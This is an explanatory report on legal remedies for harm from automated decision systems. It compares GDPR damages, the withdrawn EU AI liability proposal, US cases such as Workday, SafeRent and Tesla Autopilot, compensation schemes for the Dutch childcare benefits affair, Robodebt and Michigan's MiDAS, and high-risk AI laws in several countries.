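### Damages under Article 82 of the GDPR

If the tool had instead misread the dates on the applicant's CV, discrimination law would not help her, because the mistake would have nothing to do with her sex. She could still claim under Article 82 of the GDPR, which gives people a right to compensation for material or non-material damage caused by a breach of the regulation. Possible breaches include using inaccurate data or making an unlawful automated decision.

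Austria's postal service used an algorithm to estimate people's party preferences from social and demographic data. A man it had linked to a particular party claimed €1,000 for his distress. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a breach alone did not entitle him to compensation and that he had to prove actual damage and a causal link. But it rejected any minimum level of seriousness, so minor distress can count.

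Later in 2023, the Court held that national courts must presume that the organisation responsible for the data was at fault unless it proves otherwise. The Court also ruled that damages under Article 82 serve only to compensate, so a deliberate breach does not lead to a higher award. In *Quirin Privatbank* (2025), a German bank had sent a message about a job applicant's salary demands to someone he knew. The Court accepted that feelings such as worry and annoyance can be damage if the applicant proves that the breach caused them.

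Awards for distress over a data breach are usually small. In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 each for people who had lost control of their data in a Facebook leak.

Lost wages could be worth far more, but the applicant would have to prove that she would have got the job. If all 50 people on the shortlist had an equal chance, hers would have been 2%. A court that compensates only for losses that probably occurred would award her nothing for lost wages. A court that pays for lost chances might award 2% of a year's pay, or €720, which is less than many lawyers would charge to prepare the case. Such low awards are one reason for collective lawsuits.

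She can also try suing for negligence, but she would have to prove that the employer or the tool's provider was at fault. Many countries restrict claims for purely financial loss when the parties have no contract with each other. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive was meant to make fault-based claims easier to prove.

### What the AI Liability Directive would have eased

The Commission proposed the directive on 28 September 2022 as a companion to the new Product Liability Directive. It covered fault-based claims under national law and let each country decide what counted as damage. In its questions and answers on the proposal, the European Commission (2022) said victims would get help with evidence when, for example, a provider of recruitment AI broke the rules.

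EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496* reproduces the articles. The applicant could have used them as follows:

1. She asks the employer and the tool's provider for evidence about the system. If they refuse, she can ask a court to order disclosure before she sues, provided that her claim is plausible.
2. If a defendant disobeys a disclosure order during the lawsuit, the court presumes that it breached the duty in question.
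3. Once she has shown such a breach, the court presumes that it influenced her score, if this is reasonably likely.

The relevant breaches included a provider using poor training data or failing to correct or recall a faulty system immediately. They also included a deployer ignoring the instructions or failing to suspend the system when necessary. People could therefore have more easily won lawsuits against a provider that left a known fault in place, which would have given the provider another reason to act without waiting for an order.

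Under the proposal, the applicant would still have had to prove the breach, unless the defendant withheld evidence, and to prove that her low score caused her loss. The presumption would not have covered whether she would have got the job. For high-risk systems, a defendant could also have rebutted the presumption by showing that she had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the presumed link herself.

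### Withdrawal and calls for a new proposal

The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposed AI liability directive, citing "no foreseeable agreement". Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary in May 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline of the proposal, *AI liability directive*. The legal affairs committee, which was responsible for the proposal, had still been working on it. The withdrawal became official in October 2025. In December the legal affairs committee decided not to challenge it in court, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action* records.

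The dispute resumed in a parliamentary debate in October 2026. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed the withdrawal on "big reluctance" among national governments and said that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability. Socialist and Green members called for new rules, and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants them to cover harm during testing and development as well. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was sufficient and that Europe needed less regulation. The Commission has not made a new proposal.

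Opponents have also argued that existing law leaves no gap. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* quotes a Liberal member who had heard from many stakeholders that "there is no known case" outside the current rules. This is true only in a narrow sense. The applicant whose CV the tool misread has a claim under the GDPR and perhaps under negligence law, but she may never obtain the evidence to prove it, and nobody would then count hers as a case the law failed to cover. The AI Act's fines do not compensate victims either, as the Socialist member Brando Benifei points out.

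Axel Voss, the German conservative who led Parliament's work on the proposal, told Euronews (2025) that without it companies would face 27 different national systems. Uncertainty about liability does seem to concern businesses. In a 2020 survey cited by the Commission, 43% of companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so named liability as an external obstacle, making it the most frequently named. But the proposal would have removed only some of the differences between countries, since it let them keep their own definitions of fault and adopt rules more favourable to claimants.

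Supporters also say that liability rules would not burden careful companies much. Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* reports an adviser to Voss's argument that such rules apply only after harm occurs and do not set design requirements. The rules would still bring insurance and legal costs, which would be harder for small suppliers to absorb than for large ones.

Bertolini (2025) goes further in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for Parliament, and recommends strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single responsible operator. The woman with the tumour would then not have to work out whether the developer, the hospital or the doctor was to blame. Strict liability is harder to apply to hiring because an employer cannot owe damages to everyone its tool rejects. A court would still have to decide which rejections were wrongful.

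The right to obtain evidence before a lawsuit is the part most worth reviving. It would help the applicant find out whether she has a case, and it would be a small burden on a supplier whose records are in order. A presumption about the causal link is less useful to someone who cannot yet show that anyone broke a rule.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In an American case, a jury divided responsibility between the maker of an automated system and its user. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car ran through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph. It hit a parked Chevrolet, killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The crash happened more than four years before the Autopilot recall. *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese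 news report, summarises the crash and the appeal.

Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, who had overridden the car's automatic speed control by pressing the accelerator. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, including about $43 million for Tesla's share. It also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which brought the company's total to about $243 million.

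Tesla appealed. On 9 July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. If the limit is based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, it would cut the punitive damages to about $129 million and Tesla's total to about $172 million. The attorneys general argue that excessive punitive damages hold back useful innovation and that the trial court should have applied Florida's legal limit. A bill to restrict the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems failed in the Florida Senate in March 2026, but its sponsor can introduce it again.

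The verdict concerns one crash and does not bind other juries, but it shows that a driver's obvious carelessness need not relieve the manufacturer of all responsibility, especially if the manufacturer could have foreseen it. When a case settles, no jury decides who was to blame, so settlements limit what other cases can add. In September 2026, Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reported the settlement of another such lawsuit.

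European law would divide liability differently. If a court found the car defective under the Product Liability Directive, Benavides's family could claim the full compensatory damages from Tesla despite McGee's mistake, and Tesla could then try to recover part of that money from McGee. If McGee had been injured, his own carelessness could have reduced or eliminated his claim. European courts generally award far less than American juries and seldom award punitive damages.

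### Is compliance a defence?

A company that has followed every rule may still have to pay compensation. The Product Liability Directive gives manufacturers a defence based on compliance with legal requirements, but only if those requirements themselves caused the defect. For example, a manufacturer could use this defence if a law required its scan-reading software to use an outdated image format, and that format made the software miss tumours. Passing a conformity assessment would not be enough on its own.

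Harmonised standards help manufacturers even less with this exemption, because companies are free to use other methods. A manufacturer that follows a cited standard can still avoid the presumption of a defect that applies when a mandatory rule is broken, and its compliance is useful evidence that the product was reasonably safe. The woman with the tumour could counter that evidence with the test results showing how many more tumours the software missed after the update.

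In a negligence case, following a recognised standard is usually evidence that a company took care, but a court can still find that it should have done more. A supplier that knows its hiring tool rejects good applicants cannot rely indefinitely on a test the tool passed three years earlier. Compliance is an even weaker defence to a discrimination claim, which does not depend on fault. A CE mark would not help an employer justify a gap between men and women, though a careful study showing that the tool predicts job performance might.

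American law gives some manufacturers more protection. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a catheter burst in his artery during surgery. The US Supreme Court held that the FDA's premarket approval of the catheter barred his state-law claims that it was unsafe, because those claims would have imposed requirements beyond the federal ones. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's rules and state law gives them a matching claim. The ruling covers devices that went through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. The great majority of AI devices reach the market by an easier route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. That route generally does not block state-law safety claims.

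## Collective lawsuits and government compensation schemes

A cleaner whose benefit payments stop for three weeks might lose €400 in late fees and interest. To prove that faulty software was responsible, she would need a lawyer and a statistician, who might charge €60,000 between them. Hardly anyone would sue for that, however strong the case. If a thousand cleaners sue together, the same evidence costs each of them €60. Together they also have enough files to show a pattern. Without a collective lawsuit, the supplier may never face a claim large enough to make fixing the software worthwhile.

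### The Representative Actions Directive

Since June 2023, the EU's Representative Actions Directive has required every member state to let certain organisations, mostly consumer associations, sue businesses on behalf of consumers. To sue in another member state, an association must be non-profit, have done at least 12 months of public consumer-protection work and be independent of businesses with an interest in the case.

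The directive covers breaches of a list of EU laws, and Article 110 of the AI Act added the Act to that list. A consumer association could therefore already sue over a prohibited AI practice, but it can sue over the high-risk duties only once they apply.

Suppose a bank uses a credit-scoring system that wrongly rejects thousands of people, and an association seeks an injunction ordering the bank to stop. The association does not have to prove that any applicant lost money or that the bank was careless, and no applicant has to sign up to the case. Compensation is harder to get because the directive creates no new right to damages, so the association must rely on the same liability rules as an individual claimant, such as those in data-protection or discrimination law. But it can ask the court to make the bank disclose evidence, and the time limits for individual claims stop running while the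 case is pending.

The directive protects only consumers, and only against traders. A loan applicant is a consumer. A job applicant probably is not, because she is looking for work, and a benefits office is not a trader. Two of the most important uses in Annex III therefore fall largely outside the directive. Some countries' own laws go further:

| Country | Who is in the group | Whom the group can sue | Commercial funding |
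|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Residents, unless they opt out | Businesses, employers and public bodies | Allowed, under court supervision |
| France, since 2025 | Only people who join | Businesses, employers and public bodies | Allowed, with checks for conflicts of interest |
| Germany | Only people who register | Businesses | Allowed if the funder gets no more than 10% |
| Ireland | Only people who join | Businesses | Largely prohibited |

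Consumer associations seldom have money for a long lawsuit, and the loser normally pays the winner's costs. The directive requires member states to ensure that costs do not prevent these lawsuits, but they can choose the method, such as grants or lower court fees. Commercial funders pay for a case in return for a share of any award.

Suppose a funder risks €200,000 on a case with an even chance of success, and the defendant refunds the funder's costs if the case succeeds. The funder needs a commission of €200,000 to break even. Under Germany's 10% limit, the award would have to be €2 million, or €400 each for 5,000 people. If the funder could take 25%, an award of €800,000 for 2,000 people would be enough. A low limit leaves more money for the members of large groups but makes it harder for small groups to sue. The thousand cleaners, with €400,000 at stake, would not find a funder at either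 rate.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, an American company whose software many employers use to handle applications. He was rejected for all of them, once in the middle of the night and less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

American discrimination law mainly binds employers, employment agencies and their agents. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains that Mobley argues Workday is liable as the employers' agent, rather than as his employer, because they delegated part of their applicant screening to it. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed this argument to proceed, though she did not accept that Workday was an employment agency.

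Mobley relies on "disparate impact", the American counterpart of indirect discrimination in Europe. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported him at first. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the guidance on AI hiring tools the commission had cited was later deleted, and that President Trump ordered the commission in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact. Private plaintiffs can still use the theory.

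In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective lawsuit over age discrimination. According to Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim*, she considered the applicants similar enough to sue together because they all challenged one policy, the use of Workday's recommendations to score, sort, rank or screen people. Applicants over 40 could then opt in.

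Workday argued that federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. Judge Lin ruled against the company and in July 2026 refused to let it appeal early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June, she had also allowed the claims under California law to proceed.

The latest filings date from 10 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and that the plaintiffs also want nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination, which could include millions of applicants. Workday wants the judge to refuse those classes and break up the age group. It describes itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two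 companies built the three disputed features, each employer decides whether to switch them on, and there is no evidence the software scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday and others had to disclose do not include it. This is a serious gap in the plaintiffs' case. But applicants cannot reasonably be expected to know whether software scored them, since only Workday and its customers could have recorded it. If the judge breaks up the group because those records are missing, vendors will have a reason to keep fewer of them.

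The company's comparison of employers is less convincing. The company says applicants reported the same results, rejection or no reply, from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that did not. But most applicants for most jobs are rejected, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether the features made rejection more likely for older people.

### Louis v. SafeRent

In 2021, a company that managed flats in Massachusetts rejected Mary Louis, a Black woman, because of a low score from the tenant-screening company SafeRent. She could show that she had paid her rent on time for 16 years, and she had a housing voucher, which meant a public authority would pay part of her rent.

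SafeRent's score took no account of Louis's housing voucher, and landlords could not adjust the score. According to her lawyers, Cohen Milstein, public authorities pay more than 73% of a voucher holder's rent on average, which would leave the tenant paying about $540 of a $2,000 monthly rent. Louis and others sued in 2022, arguing that the scoring put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage.

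SafeRent's defence resembled Workday's. Fortune (2024) reports that the company said landlords were responsible for the final decisions, while the US Department of Justice supported the plaintiffs' argument that a scoring company can be liable because it plays a role in access to housing. The judge allowed the main discrimination claims to proceed. SafeRent then settled for $2.275 million without admitting it had broken the law, and the court gave final approval on 20 November 2024.

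The SafeRent settlement money went to two groups of voucher holders in Massachusetts. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *SafeRent Final Approval Order* (2024) defines one group as Black and Hispanic applicants whom landlords had refused since 25 May 2020 because of their score. For five years, SafeRent must restrict its scores and its advice to accept or decline an applicant. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) reports that landlords who want a score must certify that the applicant has no voucher.

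This change to the product probably matters more than the payments because it protects future applicants. But it depends on landlords certifying truthfully, and it ends after five years. The settlement did not give anyone the flat they had lost, and no court decided whether the score was discriminatory.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score claims for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud. One of the inputs was whether a parent had Dutch nationality. Officials checked the highest-scoring claims by hand and often stopped payment in the meantime.

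The checks ruined families because of how the authority applied the law. A parent who could not prove that she had paid €200 of her own contribution might have to repay the entire €12,000 she had received. Officials also cut off large groups of parents, without using the model, because they suspected a childminding agency. Courts upheld the strict approach for years. AI selected some of the victims, but policy, human investigators and judges caused most of the harm.

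The harm began in the mid-2000s. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that the authority had acted unlawfully in one large group of cases and should compensate the parents. The National Ombudsman called for compensation that August. The authority followed neither recommendation at the time. Parents, journalists and members of parliament kept up the pressure, and in October 2019 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, ruled that the authority was allowed to reclaim less than the full amount. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Palmen is now the state secretary responsible for compensating the victims.

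Every recognised victim gets at least €30,000. By the end of 2025, the government had assessed all of the more than 69,000 applications, according to a letter published by the Dutch parliament (Staten-Generaal). By then it had paid more than €1.7 billion, or about €40,400 per victim, according to the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). This implies some 42,000 victims, about 60% of whom received exactly €30,000. These totals exclude compensation for additional damage, such as lost income or a lost home.

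That second stage is going badly. By June 2026, more than 20,000 parents had applied for additional compensation, and the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) gives an expected total of about 26,000. The original committee would have needed another ten to twenty years, so the ministry moved parents to two faster routes. One is a government website with standard amounts for each type of damage, and the other is a foundation called SGH, which bases its assessment on a parent's own story. Parents can get an offer within a month through the website, and SGH takes about three times as long, but four out of five parents choose SGH, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026).

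SGH completes about 300 cases a month but would need to complete 675 a month to meet the government's target of finishing by the end of 2027. It had about 7,250 open cases in the summer, and those alone would take two years at the current rate. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that the government no longer expects to meet the target and that each year of delay costs about €200 million. Parents can claim penalty payments when the state misses a deadline, but in June 2026 the Council of State concluded that these payments no longer make the state decide faster.

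The scheme may also pay people who were never victims. The newspaper *NRC* reported in 2026 that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. The ministry calls the report incorrect and incomplete, because the records show only which standard letters officials sent, not how parents responded. It refuses to reassess the cases because that would cause further delay and distress. This is reasonable so many years later, but it means nobody will find out how accurate the report was.

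### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple averaging rather than AI in the usual sense. It spread a person's annual income, as recorded by the tax office, evenly over the year and compared the result with the income the person had reported every two weeks while on benefits. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income for the other half. Averaging put her income at A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she appeared to have claimed too much. Unless she could prove otherwise, often with payslips several years old, the government demanded that she repay the difference.

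The scheme began in July 2015, although government lawyers had raised doubts in late 2014 about whether averaging was lawful. Officials then falsely told Cabinet that the method of calculating debts would not change. A tribunal repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers, later concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent by the beginning of 2017. The government stopped averaging only in November 2019, under pressure from lawsuits and almost five years after the first internal warning.

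By then the government had demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people through Robodebt and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Justice Beach (2026), who called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration", gave these figures in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The government admitted it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested only on averaging. Scott Morrison, the minister who took the scheme to Cabinet and later became prime minister, rejected the royal commission's criticism of him. The present government blames its Liberal predecessors.

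The victims have received money in stages. In 2020, the government agreed to refund the A$751 million and pay another A$112 million, which The Conversation describes as interest. In 2022 it distributed the A$112 million, an average of just under A$300 for each person it had collected money from. The royal commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had not seen when they settled. These suggested that officials might have known the scheme was unlawful or not cared whether it was. Two victims challenged the settlement, and the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, which Beach approved on 23 June 2026.

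People who repaid money under a Robodebt can take a fixed A$1,750 without further evidence, unless they owed at least as much as they repaid. People who did owe that much, and people who repaid nothing, can get A$1,000 if they show that the demand caused them some loss. Anyone with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment, with limits of A$50,000 for psychiatric illness and A$20,000 for some other kinds of suffering. If a Robodebt contributed to someone's death, partners and close relatives who became mentally ill as a result can also claim.

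Services Australia expects the fixed payments to arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*). The company that funded the challenge receives A$35 million, or 7.4% of the compensation. Some victims objected, but the challenge might never have come to court without a funder.

### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a computer system that compared claims with employers' records and automatically determined whether people had committed fraud. It followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread workers' earnings over weeks when they had not worked. People had about ten days to answer a questionnaire, which the agency might send to an old address or an online account they no longer used. The system could record anyone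 who did not reply as a fraudster without a human reading the file.

The penalty was up to four times the disputed amount, so a person accused of wrongly claiming $1,000 could owe $5,000 plus interest. The agency seized wages and tax refunds without due process, according to the lawsuit that Legal News describes, and some people went bankrupt.

The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015, four months after the first federal lawsuit. This was much faster than in the Netherlands or Australia, but the agency did not finish reviewing the cases of people it had already accused until 2017. Of about 40,000 fully automated findings, 85% were wrong. The error rate was lower, but still 44%, for another 22,600 findings in which staff had taken some part. The agency reversed about 44,000 findings in all and refunded about $21 million.

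Compensation for other losses took far longer. Victims filed the main class action in 2015, and Michigan argued for years that they could not sue the state for damages. The parties settled for $20 million in October 2022. The court gave final approval in January 2024, and the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced payments for the first quarter of that year.

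Only a small minority of the victims could share in the money. The State of Michigan (2022) acknowledged that a 2019 ruling by the state's Supreme Court on the short deadline for such claims reduced the number of people eligible. *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, published by the law firm Pitt McGehee Palmer Bonanni & Rivers, puts that number at more than 3,000, so the average share was at most about $6,700 before legal fees. One of the firm's lawyers told Bridge Michigan that all members of the group would recover more than 100% of their losses. That may be true of the 3,000, but tens of thousands of others got at most a refund.

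The agency attributed the problem to the limitations of an old computer system and promised a replacement in 2025. The system had faults, but someone had also decided to use it to accuse people of fraud without a human check.

### The five cases compared

| Case | From first harm to stop | From stop to payment | People affected | Money | Wrong records corrected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | Not stopped; the claims cover about six years | No payment | Unknown; more than 15,000 have joined | None | No, and no court has found an error |
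| SafeRent | At least 4 years | Under 1 year to the approval of payments | Unknown | $2.275 million | No; the limits apply to future scores |
| Dutch childcare benefits | About 14 years | 1 to 2 years for most first payments; over 7 for much additional damage | About 42,000 recognised parents, plus their families | Over €1.7 billion by the end of 2025 | Largely, for debts |
| Robodebt | 4 years | Under 1 year for the first refunds, 2 to 3 for interest, 7 to 9 for further compensation | About 433,000 | A$751 million in refunds, A$112 million in 2022, A$475 million from 2026 | Yes, the government refunded or cancelled the debts |
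| MiDAS | 2 years | About 2 years for refunds, over 8 for compensation | About 44,000 reversed findings | About $21 million in refunds and $20 million in compensation | Yes, after a review |

The three government cases are by far the largest. In all three, the authority acted on a suspicion and left the person to disprove it. Only the Dutch case involved a system that learned from data. Such systems can make suspicions harder to challenge, but in Australia a simple rule harmed 433,000 people.

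The amounts also depended as much on politics as on harm. If the A$112 million and the A$475 million were split equally among all Robodebt victims, each would get about A$1,360 on top of any refund, a small fraction of the Dutch minimum of €30,000. Dutch families often faced much larger debts, but their government also set that minimum at the height of a scandal, before it knew what most of them had lost.

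### What money repaired and what it left

Debts were the easiest lasting effect to repair, because an authority can cancel a debt it created. The Netherlands also paid off many of the parents' other debts and made creditors wait a year, so that compensation did not go straight to debt collectors. By early 2026 it had dealt with nearly all requests for help with debts, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026).

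This works less well for victims who have moved abroad. The Dutch government supports about 1,700 parents in 45 other countries, where it cannot force creditors to wait. Belgium has agreed to cooperate, but in some countries parents can lose social benefits because of the compensation. Australia had a similar problem at home. The government promised new laws in the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, so that the payments would not count as taxable income or reduce people's benefits. Services Australia still tells recipients to report changes in their bank balances, which can affect what they receive.

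Fraud labels are harder to remove. The Dutch tax authority kept a list of about 270,000 people with suspected irregularities and shared information from it with other public bodies. It shut the list down in 2020, but that did not change decisions others had already made. In Michigan, a woman who went bankrupt because of a false accusation still had the bankruptcy on her credit record after the agency reversed its finding.

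Money cannot give families back a home they lost ten years ago or the years their children spent growing up elsewhere. The authorities placed more than 2,000 children of affected Dutch parents in care, though not always because of the benefits affair. 1848.nl's *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026) covers the government's separate measures for these children. Victims' children in general receive up to €10,000 each. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, members of parliament van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the government about the ruling, which could lead to many more claims.

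A payment also has to reach the victims. People targeted by Australia's Robodebt scheme did not need to register for the money distributed in 2022, because the government already knew whose money it had collected. They had to register for the new settlement, and only about 116,000 did, although Robodebt had demanded money from 433,000 people. Individual assessments require people to come forward, but the government could have paid the fixed A$1,750 automatically to many of those who had repaid a Robodebt, including people who no longer open letters from the authority that wrongly accused them.

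## High-risk AI laws outside the European Union

A cleaner whose benefit payments stop because of a faulty fraud score would have quite different rights in Denver, Seoul or London. The laws that might help her differ in who must monitor a system after release, who must be told about harm, who enforces the rules, whether a company may correct a breach before it faces a penalty, and what an affected person can demand or sue for. Few laws outside the EU require anyone to report harm to an authority, so most of the differences concern enforcement, correction and individual rights.

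### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. The law would have required providers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and to tell the state's attorney general when they discovered any. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that the replacement drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the change to fears of overregulation, which federal pressure and the EU's delays reinforced.

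Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. It covers software whose scores, rankings or recommendations materially influence decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education, insurance, healthcare or public benefits, though it largely exempts hospitals and medical devices. Providers must tell deployers about a system's known limitations and about updates that are likely to change its results. The law requires both providers and deployers to keep records for at least three years, compared with six months for logs under the EU's AI Act, but doesn't require anyone to analyse those records for patterns.

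A deployer must disclose that it uses such a system, and a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, it must explain the system's role in plain language. The person affected can then correct factual errors in her data, but not the score itself, and ask for a human review. The reviewer must have the power to change the decision, and must look at the primary evidence and not simply default to the software's output. But the deployer owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and an employer that rejects 20,000 applicants a year will probably argue that reviewing them all would be commercially unreasonable.

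The cleaner might get none of this, because the law covers public benefits but excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology. The benefits office would say that its software falls under the exclusion. She could reply that stopping her payment is a decision about benefits, whatever the purpose of the score, and the text of the law supports both readings.

The law creates no new private right to sue, so people cannot sue over a missing notice. It does confirm that they can sue both the provider and the deployer under Colorado's existing discrimination law, with each liable in proportion to its fault. Software vendors can therefore be liable in Colorado, whereas Workday is still disputing in California whether a vendor can be liable at all. A contract cannot make an employer pay the provider's share, or the provider pay the employer's. But dividing liability by fault can reduce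 what victims collect. If a court awards an applicant $100,000 and assigns 70% of the fault to a provider that has gone bankrupt, she may collect only $30,000 from the employer, unless other Colorado law makes the employer liable for the whole sum.

### Texas and the question of intent

The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act has been in force since 1 January 2026. Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act* describes it as significantly different from the comprehensive bill that lawmakers introduced in 2024. Under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, a company may not develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and an unequal effect alone is not enough to prove intent. The benefits software would probably be lawful under this Act, since its supplier never meant to disadvantage anyone.

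Private employers and lenders do not have to monitor their systems or tell applicants about them. The attorney general must run an online complaint form, and after receiving a complaint he can demand information such as a system's known limitations and how the company monitors it. The form is for "consumers", a term that excludes people acting in an employment context, so a rejected job applicant may not be entitled to use it.

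The Act also protects companies that discover their own violations through testing. This is sensible, because a company that fears punishment for what it finds may stop testing. Read literally, however, the Act protects a company even if it doesn't fix the fault, and even if it learned of the violation from someone else's complaint. A court might well infer a duty to fix the fault. The Act also overrides local AI rules, so no Texas city could copy New York City's hiring law.

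### California's opt-out and its exceptions

From 1 January 2027, companies must comply with rules on automated decisions written by California's privacy regulator. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares these rules with Colorado's law. California's rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, and only if software makes a significant decision without real human involvement. A person counts as involved if she understands the software's output, reviews it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. If a bank employee does this for every loan, the bank is outside California's rules but may still be covered by Colorado's law, which requires only that the software's output influenced her decision.

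Businesses covered by the rules must explain on request how the system processed a person's data and reached its result. They must also let people opt out in advance or appeal to a human afterwards. They need not offer either option for tools that only assess how well applicants would do a job, if the tools work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. The software tester whose application no recruiter opened could therefore learn why she scored badly but might have no right to appeal. The rules do not cover public benefits.

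California comes somewhat closer to requiring monitoring than its neighbours do. A business must assess the risks before it uses a high-risk AI system, review the assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. Drift in the system's performance could therefore go unnoticed until the next review.

The privacy agency and the attorney general enforce the rules. Individuals cannot sue over a breach, but they can sue for discrimination, and since October 2025 separate state regulations have specified how employment discrimination law applies to automated hiring. Employers must keep the relevant data for four years, which should make it easier for rejected applicants to get evidence.

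### South Korea and Brazil

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its class of "high-impact" AI resembles the EU's high-risk class and includes AI used in hiring, loan screening, medical devices and decisions about eligibility for public services. Companies that offer such AI must manage its risks, arrange human oversight, document their safety measures and be able to explain its results as far as technically possible. The Act imposes no general duty to report harm from these systems to an authority.

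South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT can investigate and order a company to correct or suspend a dangerous system. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. That sum is trivial for a large bank, so the power to suspend a system matters far more. Korean civil-society groups object that an employer or hospital that only uses a system it bought may count as a "user", without the duties of an AI business. The Act recognises affected persons and their interest in a meaningful explanation, but gives them no new claim for damages. The country's privacy law goes further by letting people refuse certain fully automated decisions or ask for an explanation.

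Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 would go much further. The Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, but it does not appear to have become law. Under the Senate's text, people affected by a high-risk system could demand an explanation, contest the decision and ask for human review. They could enforce these rights before an authority or in court, alone or as a group. AI companies would have to report serious incidents, and fines could reach 50 million reais (roughly $9 million) per violation.

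Under the most useful provision for victims, the judge would shift the burden of proof to the company if the way a system works makes it excessively hard for the victim to prove her case. This goes further than the presumptions in the withdrawn EU directive on AI liability. The cleaner might not need to hire a statistician, though she would still need a lawyer. Companies can fairly object that a reversed burden may force them to settle weak claims, because disproving a link between the system and the harm is expensive.

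### The United Kingdom's existing regulators

The United Kingdom has no general law on high-risk AI. In 2023, the government set out principles such as safety, fairness and the ability to contest decisions, and asked existing regulators to apply them. The financial regulator supervises lenders, the data-protection regulator covers personal data in all sectors, and the medicines regulator oversees AI in medical devices. Manufacturers of medical devices must monitor them and report serious incidents, but no comparable duty to report harm exists for hiring or benefits software.

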